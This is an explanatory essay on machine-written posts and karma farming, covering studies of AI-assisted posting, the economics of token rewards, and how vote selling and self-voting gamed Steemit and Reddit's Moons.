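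Digg came back in May 2026 as a site that collects news about AI, with Rose as chief executive. It follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose didn't explain how the new site keeps bots out, but choosing whom to follow would avoid part of the problem, since a farm can't get onto the list by opening more accounts.

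### More posts, or better ones?

The share of machine-written posts can rise even if the total number of posts doesn't. This happens when people stop writing, as they have on Stack Overflow, where the number of new questions has fallen sharply. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether models make them post more.

In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 44,936 LinkedIn authors with at least four posts each and divided each author's posting history into two equal periods. Authors whose use of AI clearly rose posted 10.7% more often in the second period, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors whose use clearly fell also posted more often, by 4.5%, so something other than greater use of AI must explain at least part of the difference.

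The same study found that an author's more AI-assisted posts got more reactions and comments than the author's other posts. Most of the difference was associated with the AI-assisted posts being longer and having fewer links. People may also save AI for the posts they care about most. Wu and colleagues warn that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. Their detector also classed 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, more than Pangram's claimed error rate might suggest.

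In a sample of 16,600 Medium articles, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that those classed as human-written got 128 likes on average and those classed as machine-written got 69. The gap remained when they compared authors with similar numbers of followers.

On Reddit, comments that a detector flagged as machine-generated usually earned about as many votes as other comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the two groups in 102 cases, each covering one forum in one month. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Several of those 25 came from r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging repetitive, unpunctuated comments before ChatGPT's release, so in a few cases the higher-scoring comments may have been badly written human comments or the output of older software. Still, if generated comments earn about as many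 votes as human ones, a farm can build up an account's karma without copying anything or paying a writer.

None of these studies checked whether the posts were useful. A generated answer that fixes someone's program is as good as a human one. Stack Overflow's moderators worried about wrong answers that looked right, so votes are a poor guide to usefulness. La Cava and colleagues came a little closer by using software to rate what comments convey. In forums where people seek information, human comments conveyed more factual knowledge and personal experience, while machine-written comments conveyed more praise and encouragement. But the software rated only the wording, so a confident false statement could count as knowledge.

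## Why might a tradable token make farming worse, and why might it not?

A farm that earns tokens can sell them without first finding a customer for its accounts. Whether the money covers the farm's costs depends mostly on how long its accounts survive.

### When a farmed account pays for itself

Suppose an account earns k points a day and the farm can sell each point at a price p. Running the account costs c a day, setting it up cost a, and each day there is a chance h that the site bans it. An account with a constant daily chance of a ban lasts 1/h days on average, so a 10% chance gives it ten days. The farm makes pk − c on each of those days, and the account pays for itself if

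(pk − c)/h > a

Reddit gave out tokens called Moons in its cryptocurrency forum. At one point in mid-2021, 33.22 karma earned a dollar's worth of Moons, or about three cents a point. The other three figures in this example are invented. If a farmed account earned 50 points a day, cost 5 cents a day to run and cost $5 to set up, it would make about $1.46 a day after running costs. Such accounts would break even if they lasted about 3.4 days on average, so the site would have to ban more than 29% of them every day to make the farm lose money.

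The table changes one thing at a time in this example.

| Change | Average life the account needs |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 days |
| The site pays every four weeks and gives nothing to accounts it has banned by then | About 14 days |
| An identity check raises the set-up cost to $25 | 17 days |
| The farm puts down a $50 deposit, which the site keeps if it bans the account | 38 days |
| The token's price falls by 90% | 50 days |
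| The token's price falls by 97% | No lifetime is long enough |

The condition also applies to points with no market price, where p depends on what buyers will pay for accounts and promotion. The weakest assumption is probably that the chance of a ban stays the same, because a farm that posts more to earn more points also gives the site more chances to detect it.

### Sharing out a fixed pool

The example treats the price of a point as fixed. Many token schemes instead divide a fixed pool among everyone who earned points, so each new point makes all the others worth less.

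*Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) compares flat rewards with shared pools in airdrops, in which a crypto project gives tokens to people who have used it or done some task for it. Uniswap, an exchange, gave a flat reward of 400 tokens, worth roughly $1,200 at the time, to every address that had traded there. If a flat reward is less than it costs a farm to create a qualifying account, no farms come. If it is more, every extra account is profitable, so farms have no reason to stop. A shared pool limits farming because each account's share shrinks as more accounts join. Farms keep arriving until that share falls to the cost of creating an account, so a $100,000 pool and a cost of $2 per account lead to 50,000 farmed accounts.

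That calculation assumes that anyone can start a farm. With a limited number of farms, the pool becomes what economists call a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Each rival spends some amount e, all the rivals together spend E, and each gets a share e/E of the prize R. A rival keeps spending until another dollar brings back exactly a dollar, which happens when R(E − e)/E² = 1. If there are n equal rivals, each spends E/n, and the equation gives

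E = (n − 1)R/n

*Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017), a survey of such contests, gives this result. Ten equal farms competing for $100,000 would spend $90,000 between them. Each would pay $9,000 for a $10,000 share and keep $1,000. Two farms would spend $50,000 in total, and a hundred would spend $99,000.

The $100,000 only changes hands, but the $90,000 that rivals put into accounts and posts to win it is wasted, and the posts may also take up readers' time. However, the formula gives the same total whatever the rivals put their money into. If they were good writers, they would put $90,000 into writing to win the same pool.

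Tullock (2001) pointed out in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, that rivals need not spend as much as the prize is worth. They spend less when they are unequal. If one of two farms can produce points at half the other's cost, it takes two-thirds of the pool, and together they spend about $44,000, compared with $50,000 if their costs were equal. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, show that if additional winnings matter less and less to rivals, they may spend more than the value of a small prize but less than that of a large one.

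A proportional pool doesn't automatically reward fake accounts, since ten accounts with 100 points each collect the same as one account with 1,000. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026) prove in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* that a contest of this kind is "Sybil-proof", meaning that nobody gains by entering under several names. But their contest is for companies that do computing work for blockchains, where extra names don't reduce the cost of the work. On a site that runs on votes, extra accounts make points easier to earn because they can upvote one another. They also get around posting limits and leave the farm with other accounts to use if the site bans one.

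### What rewards do to honest contributors

Token rewards can also change how sincere people spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Because time is limited, paying for one task draws attention away from the others. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality, and teachers paid for test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

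According to the paper, when an employer can measure the paid task perfectly, the best rate of pay is the value of a little more of that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose one more forum post is worth $1 to readers, but writing it takes time the contributor would have spent on fact-checking worth 80 cents. The site should pay 20 cents for the post. If the lost fact-checking was worth $1.20, the site shouldn't pay for posts at all.

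Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and time spent on one part is taken from the other. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which is true of forum volunteers but not of farms.

Votes partly measure quality, so the argument matters most where voters miss something important, such as whether a confident answer is correct. It weakens or reverses where doing one task makes people better at the other. Someone who writes a lot of answers may get better at writing accurate ones, in which case paying for volume also improves accuracy. On the social network Farcaster, token rewards did much less to increase the likes and reposts that posts received than to increase measures of quantity, according to *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025).

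Payment can also weaken the reasons people already had for contributing, an effect economists call crowding out. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students in Israel a 50-question quiz taken from a university entrance test. Everyone got 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 got nothing more and averaged 28.4 correct answers. A second group also got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer and averaged 23.1. The groups that got one shekel and three shekels per correct answer averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

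A similar pattern appeared among pairs of teenagers who collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs who could keep 1% of what they collected and 219 for pairs who could keep 10%, so even the larger payment did no better than none.

The harm from small payments is less certain than it looks from the averages. If such payments made no difference, chance would still produce gaps this large about one time in ten. Much of the gap in the quiz also came from students who barely tried. Of the 40 students offered the tiny payment, 11 got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the unpaid students. But site owners could easily make the mistake of offering small payments. When Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students money based on a quiz-taker's results, 46 chose to give up part of it to fund the tenth-of-a-shekel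 payment, which on average made the results worse.

Token rewards are often small, but a reward too small to motivate a person can still attract a farm that collects it on many accounts. *Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?* (Thelwall, 2017) reports that a new member's first post on Steemit typically earned about a cent. Even the $1.51 a day in the Moons example might strike a knowledgeable volunteer as poor pay for an hour's work, but a farm with a thousand such accounts would take in about $1,500 a day.

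### Why a token might help

Adequate payment may attract some people who could write something useful but have better-paid things to do. The better-paid students in the quiz outperformed the unpaid ones. This can work on a forum only if voters recognise good contributions and farms can't win the same votes more cheaply. Otherwise farms drive the value of a point down towards what it costs them to earn one, and people who need more than that to write stop writing.

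Whether a token attracts farms can depend on the size of the reward pool. Halaburda and colleagues consider a case in which genuine users can do a rewarded task cheaply from their existing account but would find a second account expensive to maintain. A small pool then attracts only genuine users. Farms join when the pool is big enough to cover their costs as well.

Farmed work can be useful. In another of the paper's examples, the work costs genuine users four times as much as it costs farms. If the platform keeps farms out, it buys none of the work and 60% of its potential users join. If it lets them in, it buys enough work to attract everyone. This requires the work to be equally good whoever does it, as when people lend money to an exchange so that others can trade. Reviews and other content may be worth more from real users, as Halaburda and colleagues note, and fake votes don't help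 readers at all. When farmed work is worse, the platform may still profit from its low price while users would be better off without it.

A second argument for tokens is that people look after what they own. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain fast-food franchises. Franchisees at chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually got no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large bonus might chase sales and let the restaurant deteriorate, but a franchisee would bear the loss. People who hold a site's token could also lose money if spam drives readers away, so they have a reason to report spam and not to post it.

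The more tokens people hold, the more reason they have to protect the token's value. Suppose a junk post earns its writer $1.50 and lowers the combined value of all the tokens by $100. A writer who owns 0.1% of them loses 10 cents and still comes out ahead, while one who owns 2% loses $2 and is better off not posting. Policing has the same problem, because the benefit of one holder's spam report is shared among all holders. Hillman and Long explain that if each unit of effort is equally burdensome, only the person who values a shared benefit most will contribute, but if the first bit of effort is almost no burden, everyone will contribute something. Small holders may therefore click a report button, but they are unlikely to spend an evening tracing a vote ring.

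The argument also assumes that holders keep their tokens and that the price reflects the site's quality. Someone who sells their tokens as soon as they receive them has no financial reason to protect the site. Holders may also tolerate fake accounts that make the site appear to be growing, since new investors can push up the price even if the posts are bad.

Finally, a site can require accounts to put down tokens that they lose if they cheat. A deposit of size s changes the break-even condition to

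(pk − c)/h > a + s

With the $50 deposit in the table, the account has to last 38 days instead of 3.4. Many blockchains use a related method called proof of stake, in which people lock up tokens to help run the network. Garimidi and colleagues describe it as a defence against Sybil accounts.

A deposit deters farming only if the site catches cheats. A farm that never gets caught gets its deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. The site must also rarely punish honest people, or they won't risk $50 to join a discussion. A deposit held in tokens loses value when their price falls, but so does the reward for farming.

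### How tokens differ from cash

Most of these arguments apply to any kind of money. The multitask theory was about wages and bonuses, and Gneezy and Rustichini paid in shekels. Cash rewards also attract fake accounts. Halaburda and colleagues mention one person who reportedly used 487 accounts to make $194,800 from the delivery company DoorDash's referral bonuses. PayPal said it had found 4.5 million accounts that it believed people had opened illegitimately, and linked them to its increased use of incentive campaigns.

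Tokens do remove some obstacles to farming. A site that pays cash usually sends it to a bank account or through a payment company, which may ask for a legal name and notice when fifty contributors give the same one. Wallets usually involve no such check, which lowers the set-up cost, *a*, in the break-even condition. A site could still check people's identities before sending them tokens, which would remove much of this difference.

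The farm can also sell its tokens immediately, without waiting to reach a minimum payout. Halaburda and colleagues cite a study which found that 41% of recipients of an airdrop by the trading service ParaSwap sold their tokens immediately. Some of them were probably genuine users who preferred the money.

The market sets a token's price, so a tenfold rise can make accounts that were barely worth running very profitable overnight, whereas cash payments rise only if the site raises its rates. A site can also create tokens without having the cash to pay for them, as Steemit did. Thelwall notes that voters there gave up nothing by rewarding a post, because the money came from a central pool that new tokens replenished. If the added supply lowers the price, existing holders bear the cost. A site that had to pay the same sum in cash every month might check more carefully what it was paying for.

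People may start farming before a token exists. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, gave its users tokens worth roughly $1.6 billion at the launch-day price, and payouts like that encourage people to build up accounts on other services that might do the same. Halaburda and colleagues point out that even a project that rewards only past activity can attract people who guessed a reward was coming. Cash bonuses could have this effect too, but companies seldom pay that much for past use.

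### Predictions that evidence could refute

If farms come for the resale value, the number of new accounts should follow the token's price, and more closely than in similar forums without a token. When the price falls, the break-even condition predicts that farms will first stop opening accounts, because a new one has to earn back its set-up cost. They should keep existing accounts going as long as the daily takings cover the daily running cost. In the Moons example, an account the farm had already paid for would remain worth running until the price had fallen by almost 97%. If farming doesn't respond to large price changes, either the farms want something other than the token or their costs are too low for the price to matter.

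If the multitask argument is right, paid contributors should do more of what earns votes and less of what voters can't easily see, such as checking facts. A rise in both would count against the argument. If crowding out occurs, people who contributed before the token arrived should contribute less when payments are very small, and more as payments grow.

The two theories also differ about what happens when payments end. Under the multitask theory, contributors would go back to dividing their time as they did before, but under some versions of crowding out they would not. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, who paid students to solve a puzzle and then stopped paying them. Afterwards, they spent less time on it than students he had never paid.

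If the ownership argument is right, people who keep their tokens should report more spam than similar people who sell them, and large holders should report the most. If tokens are worse than cash, they should attract more Sybil accounts than cash rewards of the same value. If both attract the same number, the problem is paying for posts, and switching from tokens to cash won't fix it.

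## How was Steemit's reward system gamed?

Steemit, a blogging site that began paying writers in 2016, issues its own token, STEEM, and pays users for voting as well as writing. A vote counts for more if the voter holds more tokens, so a farm gains no influence by splitting the same tokens among a thousand accounts. Token holders instead gamed the system by voting for their own posts or selling their votes to other writers. Some large holders rented out their voting power to accounts that sold votes.

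### How a vote turned into tokens

Steemit runs on a blockchain called Steem. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, could find no full official account of the reward formulas, so they worked them out from the source code. Under the rules of 2018, payment took five steps:

1. The blockchain created new tokens and put a set number of them in a reward pool. In August 2018 this was about 53,800 STEEM a day, or roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate the researchers use.
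2. Users who wanted a say in dividing the pool locked up their STEEM, which turned it into "Steem Power". They could get it back only in 13 weekly instalments.
3. They voted on posts. A full-strength vote used up about 2% of a user's voting power, which recovered by 20 percentage points a day, so a user could keep up about ten such votes a day.
4. Seven days after a post appeared, it took a share of the pool that depended on the weight of its votes.
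5. The author got 75% of the post's reward, and the voters divided the other 25%.

Early voters got more of that 25%. If the earlier votes on a post weigh b, a new vote weighs v, and all the votes eventually weigh T, the new voter's part of the voters' money is

(√(b + v) − √b)/√T

Steemit paid early voters more, so if 100 people cast equal votes, the first got 10% of the voters' reward and the last got 0.5%. To discourage instant voting, the rules gave the author part of a voter's reward if the vote came within 30 minutes of the post. Someone who voted after one minute kept a thirtieth. Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared and again just after 30 minutes. Six seconds is too short to read a blog post, so software probably cast many of the votes in the first peak.

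*Steem*, the site's white paper (Larimer, Scott and colleagues, 2016), explains why votes depend on tokens. Sites that give each user one vote have to hunt for Sybil accounts (multiple accounts run by one person), but on Steemit an account without tokens has no influence. The designers also hoped locking up tokens, originally for two years, would make voters care about the token's long-term value.

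### Squared rewards and linear rewards

When voters can direct money from a shared pool, each of them is tempted to direct it to themselves. Larimer and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. One selfish voter profits at almost no cost to the token's value, but if everyone votes selfishly, the token never catches on. Their solution was to square the votes, so that a post with votes v received

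v² / (the sum of v² over all posts)

of the pool. One post with 100 units of votes scores 10,000. Ten posts with 10 units each score 100 apiece, or 1,000 together, so the single post earns ten times as much as all ten. A user whose only supporter was themselves would therefore earn very little.

However, this held only for small holders. Someone with 100 units who voted for their own post scored 10,000, while someone with one unit scored 1, so the large holder earned 100 times as much per unit. Larimer and colleagues acknowledged that squaring gave large holders even more reason to vote for themselves than a linear rule would.

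Squaring also encouraged people to vote for posts that were already popular. A vote of weight s raises the score of a post with v votes by 2vs + s², so one more unit adds 1 point to a post with no votes and 201 points to a post with 100. Small holders could profit by forming a vote ring. A hundred people with one unit each score 100 in total if they vote for their own posts, but 10,000 if they all vote for one post and split the money. The white paper mentions this possibility too.

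Steem dropped the squared rule on 20 June 2017 in an update called Hardfork 19. A hard fork is a change to a blockchain's rules that all the computers running it have to adopt. In *reward curve deep dive*, the Steemit engineer Vandeberg gives an example in which Alice's comment gets twice as many votes as Bob's but earns four times as much, and calls the result unfair.

Under the new linear rule, a post's share of the pool equaled its share of the votes. One post with 100 units now earned the same as ten posts with 10 each combined. That was better for writers with small audiences, but it also made self-voting profitable at every scale. A user with 1% of the votes cast could take 1% of the pool, or about 538 STEEM a day in August 2018, by voting only for their own posts. They needed no readers or accomplices. Someone who used the same votes on other people's posts shared only in the 25% set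 aside for voters, so they typically earned about a quarter as much.

The designers' other answer to abuse was the downvote, which reduces a post's reward. They compared users to crabs in a bucket, which supposedly pull down any crab that tries to climb out, and expected users to downvote anyone they saw profiting unfairly. But they also wrote that "Eliminating 'abuse' is not possible", and argued that even the abusers were doing work and helping to spread the currency. *Steem* (2017), the white paper's next edition, repeats all of this and still describes the prisoner's dilemma, although the squared rule meant to solve it was gone.

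Downvotes were a weak defence because they used the same voting power as upvotes. Users who downvoted a cheat gave up the reward they could have earned by upvoting a good post.

### Buying and selling votes

The linear rule made votes easy to price because a vote of a given weight directed about the same amount of money to any post. Under the squared rule, a vote's value had depended on how many other votes the post would get.

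Vote selling means casting upvotes for payment. On Steemit, a writer would send tokens to a seller with a link to the post in the payment's message field, and the seller would vote for the post. The blockchain recorded both steps publicly. Li and Palanisamy searched the 18,172,530 transfers made between March 2016 and August 2018 for this pattern. In 5,031,737 of them, the message contained only a link to a post. In 2,939,051 of those, or 16.17% of all transfers, the recipient then voted for the linked post within seven days of its publication.

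The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, or just under $9 a trade. Many of the suspected sellers operated openly, under names containing words like "boost", "promote" or "upvote".

Most of these trades are hard to explain innocently. A few might be tips to a friend who later happened to vote, but not 113,068 payments to one account. The study therefore shows that people sold votes on a large scale. The 16% figure is a share of transfers, so it doesn't show that 16% of votes were bought. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, about seven times the number of suspicious trades in the whole period. A bought vote could also carry far more weight than an ordinary one, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the reward pool the trades redirected.

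The researchers call the sellers suspected bots, but a person could have cast some of the votes by hand. The test would also miss deals paid for in another currency or with a differently worded payment message. It doesn't show whether the promoted posts were bad.

Sellers needed a lot of voting power, and many of them rented it. Steem let users delegate Steem Power to another account, which could then vote with it. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *SteemOps* that the owner kept the tokens and could take the power back at any time. Li and Palanisamy found that most of the 30 highest-earning suspected sellers made regular payments to several suppliers. The largest supplier had earned more than $1.5 million.

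This is evidence against the designers' hope that large holders would protect the site, although some holders may have thought vote selling did no harm.

### Were paid votes a kind of advertising?

Buying votes can reasonably be defended. New writers had no followers, so few people would find their posts. They could pay for votes to move a post up the page, much as a shop pays for a better position in search results. The payments were also public, unlike the secret purchase of Reddit votes.

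But an ordinary advertiser spends money hoping to win customers, while a Steemit writer could get the money back from the reward pool. Suppose a vote moves $10 to a post. The writer gets $7.50, and the seller, as the voter, can get up to $2.50. If the writer pays $8 for the vote, they lose 50 cents in exchange for being seen. If they pay $7, they make 50 cents even if nobody reads the post, so the vote isn't really an advertisement.

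The seller does well in both cases. At a price of $7 they get up to $9.50, nearly as much as the $10 they could get by voting for their own post, and they don't have to write anything. Other writers get smaller shares of the pool as a result. The votes also mislead readers who take them for other people's honest opinions. The blockchain recorded each payment, but few readers would search it before deciding what to read.

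### Which posts earned money?

Most writers earned nothing without help. Thelwall analysed English posts published up to July 2017, almost all under the squared rule. Of 58,054 first posts, 82.2% earned nothing, and one earned $20,680.83. Of 925,092 later posts, 78.2% earned nothing, and the most successful earned $44,529.19. (The study's abstract calls the 925,092 first posts, but its methods section shows they came later.) A squared rule would produce this sort of gap, although popularity is very uneven on most sites.

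Friendly first posts did better than informative ones. The word "SteemIt" appeared in 43.7% of first posts that earned at least ten cents and in 20.3% of those that earned less, often in greetings to the community. Words such as "my", "name" and "friend" were also more common in the higher-earning posts. First posts with a "follow me" request averaged about three cents, compared with just over one cent for all first posts. News, recipes and diet advice tended to earn less. This shows that votes rewarded personal connections at least as much as useful content, though it isn't necessarily a sign of cheating, since people like to welcome newcomers.

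Crudely automated posts seem to have earned little. Among later posts, the words most typical of low-earning ones came largely from repetitive financial news, competition entries and scams, some of them at least partly automated. Thelwall couldn't tell how many of the better-paid posts were also automated.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, studied bots that published posts to earn rewards. They write that downvotes had made frequent spam unprofitable, so the bots had started writing more meaningful posts that looked human-written.

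Their method detects bots by looking for templated posts. It lists the words that recur across an account's posts, then measures how far each post's vocabulary is from that list. A bot that fills in the same form every day, such as a price report, produces many posts that are a similar, short distance from the list. The method scored 83.7 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a detector misses bots or labels humans as bots. A standard method that gives more weight to unusual words scored 79.4, and counting frequent words scored 62.8.

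Kim and colleagues also mention 14 spammers, a tiny group, of whom only two seemed to be posting bots and 12 were people.

### Could honest voting have worked?

Even if nobody had cheated, votes weighted by tokens might not have put the best posts on top. If one person with three tokens prefers post A, and two people with one token each prefer post B, post A wins by three to two, although most people prefer B. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this, using a model in which each voter gives each post a value between 0 and 1, and the best post is the one with the highest total. If voters hold different numbers of tokens, there is always some set of posts for which honest voting fails to put the best one first.

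If voters have equal holdings and vote honestly, they rank every list of posts correctly as long as they have time to recover their full voting power between votes. Recovering from a full-strength vote takes about 2.4 hours, and voting on a post lasts seven days, so each voter has time for 70 posts. With more than 70, some lists will have the wrong post on top, and Steemit had far more than that each week.

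The researchers then simulated a vote ring. They started with 100 honest voters and 100 posts, including one that nobody liked, which began at the bottom. The ring's members voted only for that post. With about 50 members, the ring lifted it above all the others.

Fifty fake accounts would not have been enough to do this on the real site. Everyone in the simulation had the same number of tokens, so a ring of 50 controlled a third of all voting power. On Steemit, a farm would have had to buy or rent that share. The honest voters in the simulation also couldn't downvote, and downvotes might have stopped the ring or made it more expensive.

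Even one selfish voter spoiled most of the ranking by the study's main measure. That measure is strict because it counts correctly ranked posts from the top and stops at the first one out of order, so a list with one misplaced post near the top would score badly even if the rest were perfect.

### The 2019 rules

By 2019 many users thought vote sellers dominated Steemit. They called these sellers bid bots because buyers bid for a share of each vote. In *Hardfork 21*, a user called timcliff supported a package of three changes to the reward rules. A critical reply, *The Reduced Author Rewards of The Economic Improvement Proposal is Moronic*, quotes timcliff's first reason as "Bid bots pretty much rule the platform."

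Steemit proposed the package in *Improving the Economics of Steem* and insisted that the three changes had to come together. They took effect in 2019 as part of Hardfork 21:

- **A new reward curve.** The curve bent upwards for posts with few votes and became nearly straight for posts with many. Steemit expected posts that would have made more than about 20 STEEM to earn more and the rest to earn less, according to *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING*.
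- **More for voters.** Authors and voters now split each reward equally, where authors had previously taken 75%.
- **Free downvotes.** Each user got a separate allowance for downvoting equal to 25% of their normal voting power, as *The Economic Theory of HF21's EIP* explains. They could use it without losing any rewards from upvoting.

The simple function v²/(v + 10) has the same shape as the new curve. The table uses it to illustrate how the combined score of 100 units of votes depends on how people spread them.

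| How the 100 units are spread | Squared rule | Linear rule | Curve shaped like the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post with 100 units | 10,000 | 100 | 91 |
| Ten posts with 10 units each | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| A hundred posts with 1 unit each | 100 | 100 | 9 |

The new curve made it unprofitable for users to scatter small votes over dozens of their own comments, where nobody would notice them. To earn a good return, they had to concentrate their votes on a few posts, which other users could see and downvote for free. The changes depended on one another, because without the downvotes the curve would only have helped large holders.

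Splitting rewards equally between authors and voters reduced the advantage of selfish voting. Users who voted for their own posts had earned about four times as much as those who voted for other people's, and now earned about twice as much. A $10 vote now earned the post's author $5 instead of $7.50, so vote buyers could no longer profit at the old prices. But vote sellers now received up to $5 as voters, so they could afford to charge less.

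Honest writers also earned less under this rule. The hard fork cut the reward pool from 75% to 65% of new tokens to help fund development work. Together, the two changes reduced authors' share of all new tokens from about 56% to 32.5%. The critic who replied to timcliff objected that nobody had shown why paying voters more wouldn't just produce more junk.

Another critic applied the proposed curve and split to several weeks of real transactions. According to *A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal*, the only incentive this revealed was a lower return from using bid bots. Supporters wanted this, among other things, but the critic left out the free downvotes and assumed that people would behave as before.

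These were all forecasts. The *SteemOps* data run to the end of November 2019, so they could show how vote selling changed in the first months under the new rules, but Li and colleagues published them without repeating the earlier test. The total number of transfers rose from 18.2 million in August 2018 to 52.6 million by the end of the data, but this doesn't show how vote selling changed, because people also used transfers for games and ordinary payments.

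### Steemit, its new owner and Hive

Large holders also had power over the rules. According to *HF21*, a hard fork, which changes those rules, needed the approval of 17 of the top 20 "witnesses", the operators who keep the blockchain running. Users elected witnesses with votes weighted by tokens. Li and Palanisamy found that in August 2018, at least two of the three most powerful voters supported 19 of the top 20 witnesses. The user who earned the most from renting voting power to suspected vote sellers was also behind the leading witness, and so had a say in whether to stop vote selling.

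In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron, bought the company behind Steemit, according to Loxal's *Steem*. The company held enough tokens to decide the election of witnesses. Users who opposed the takeover copied the blockchain that March and continued it under the name Hive, without the company's tokens. This made Hive less dependent on a single owner, but it kept the shared pool and the votes weighted by tokens, so its users could still vote for themselves or sell their votes.

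## What happened when Reddit attached tokens to karma?

On Steemit, a vote's weight depended on the voter's tokens, so a farm gained nothing by opening extra accounts. From May 2020 to late 2023, Reddit gave out tokens in proportion to karma in a few of its forums. Votes on Reddit don't depend on what the voter owns, so a farm could profit from extra accounts there. Members were complaining about farming within months, and the largest of these forums adopted a long series of rules against it. Nobody measured how much of the farming the tokens had caused.

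### How Reddit shared out the tokens

Reddit launched the scheme, called Community Points, in two forums on 13 May 2020, according to The Block's *Reddit to launch Ethereum-based tokens for cryptocurrency and Fortnite subreddits* (2020). Members of r/CryptoCurrency, a forum about digital currencies, earned tokens called Moons, while members of r/FortNiteBR, a forum about the video game Fortnite, earned Bricks.

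Payouts came about every four weeks. Under the launch terms reported in TechNadu's *Reddit Launches Cryptocurrency Tokens Based on Ethereum*, Reddit kept 20% of the tokens, a community reserve got another 20%, and moderators got 10%. Contributors shared the remaining half in proportion to their karma. For example, if contributors had 2 million Moons to share and had earned 4 million karma between them, each point of karma would bring half a Moon.

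Reddit promised that neither it nor the moderators could take tokens back, as Finance Magnates' *Reddit Starts Ethereum-Based ‘Community Points’ Trial* reported, so a forum had to catch karma farms before paying them. According to a Steemit user's summary of the plans, *Reddit releasing blockchain-based tokenization with "Community Points"*, Reddit would publish a list of everyone's karma before each payout, and the community would have a week to adjust it for abuse.

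At first the tokens looked harmless because they worked only on Reddit. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who specialises in cryptocurrency, told Fortune (2020) that "no one is treating it as an investment", but he warned that regulators might take an interest if Moons and Bricks became valuable in the real world.

### People start selling Moons

It took about four months for Moons to become tradable. They existed on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where people can't normally exchange tokens for anything else. Austin Griffith, an Ethereum developer, had devised a way to move them to another blockchain that had a working market. In late September 2020, members passed around instructions, as Fadilpašić describes in *Reddit’s Moon Moons & Dumps as Subreddit With 1m Members Goes ‘Yield Farming’*. On 26 September the price rose from under 2 cents to 35 cents, and within days it was back below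 8 cents. The value of 1,000 Moons had gone from $16 to $350 and down to $77.

Only 7,739 wallet addresses held Moons, though the forum had 1.1 million members. The top three addresses held about 45% of the total, but the largest two were probably reserves rather than users' rewards. They held 18.5% and 18%, close to the shares set aside for Reddit and the community.

One member complained that Moons had turned the forum into "a yield farming platform" and wanted the moderators to ban karma farmers. Others compared it to Steemit. These complaints came within days of the price jump, too soon to show that posting had changed. They do show that some members disliked mixing karma with money from the start.

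By early 2023 a Moon was worth about 13 cents and all Moons together about $15 million, according to Blockworks' *Reddit’s Crypto Moons Upvote a 73% Surge in 2023* (2023), although few people traded them. Companies were spending several thousand dollars' worth of Moons at a time on banner ads and Q&A sessions in the forum. BeInCrypto's *Reddit MOON Farming as a Full-Time Job?* mentions a user who reportedly made $400 over a few months by writing relatable posts. Another user charted how many Moons it would take to match the minimum wage in various countries.

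Members called this "Moon farming", but they used the phrase for anyone who posted a lot to earn Moons, including enthusiasts with a single account. Complaints about Moon farmers are therefore not necessarily about fake accounts.

Mr_Bob_Ferguson, a member whom Blockworks interviewed, blamed the voting. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the member said, a comment saying its managers belonged in jail would always get more votes than a detailed, careful reply. The member also admitted to posting more because of Moons. This is one person's impression, but it fits the prediction that paying members for the votes they receive will produce more of whatever voters like, useful or not.

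### What the forum voted to change

Members of r/CryptoCurrency could vote on how karma turned into Moons. They numbered their proposals, starting with CCIP-001 in November 2020, and had reached CCIP-075 by September 2023. The table lists some that dealt with farming or low-effort posts.

| Proposal | Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIP-001 | November 2020 | Count karma from comments double | Adopted, dropped in 2024 |
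| CCIP-003 | February 2021 | Count no more than 1,000 karma from one post or comment | Adopted, dropped in 2024 |
| CCIP-007 | April 2021 | Count no more than 15,000 karma per user in each payout | Adopted, replaced in 2022 |
| CCIP-011 | August 2021 | Pay nothing for content that moderators remove | Passed |
| CCIP-013 | August 2021 | Exclude a user for stealing content and spamming | Passed |
| CCIP-015 | September 2021 | Discourage "extreme Moon farming spam" | Passed |
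| CCIP-016 | September 2021 | Exclude a network of accounts from that payout | Passed |
| CCIP-018 | October 2021 | Exclude users who got around the karma limits | Passed |
| CCIP-022 | November 2021 | Stop counting comments on comedy posts double | Failed |
| CCIP-030 | April 2022 | Pay less to users who sell their Moons | Adopted, dropped in 2024 |
| CCIP-038 | August 2022 | Halve the karma from posts that link to other sites | Adopted, dropped in 2024 |
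| CCIP-058 | April 2023 | Ban posts written with ChatGPT or other AI | Passed |

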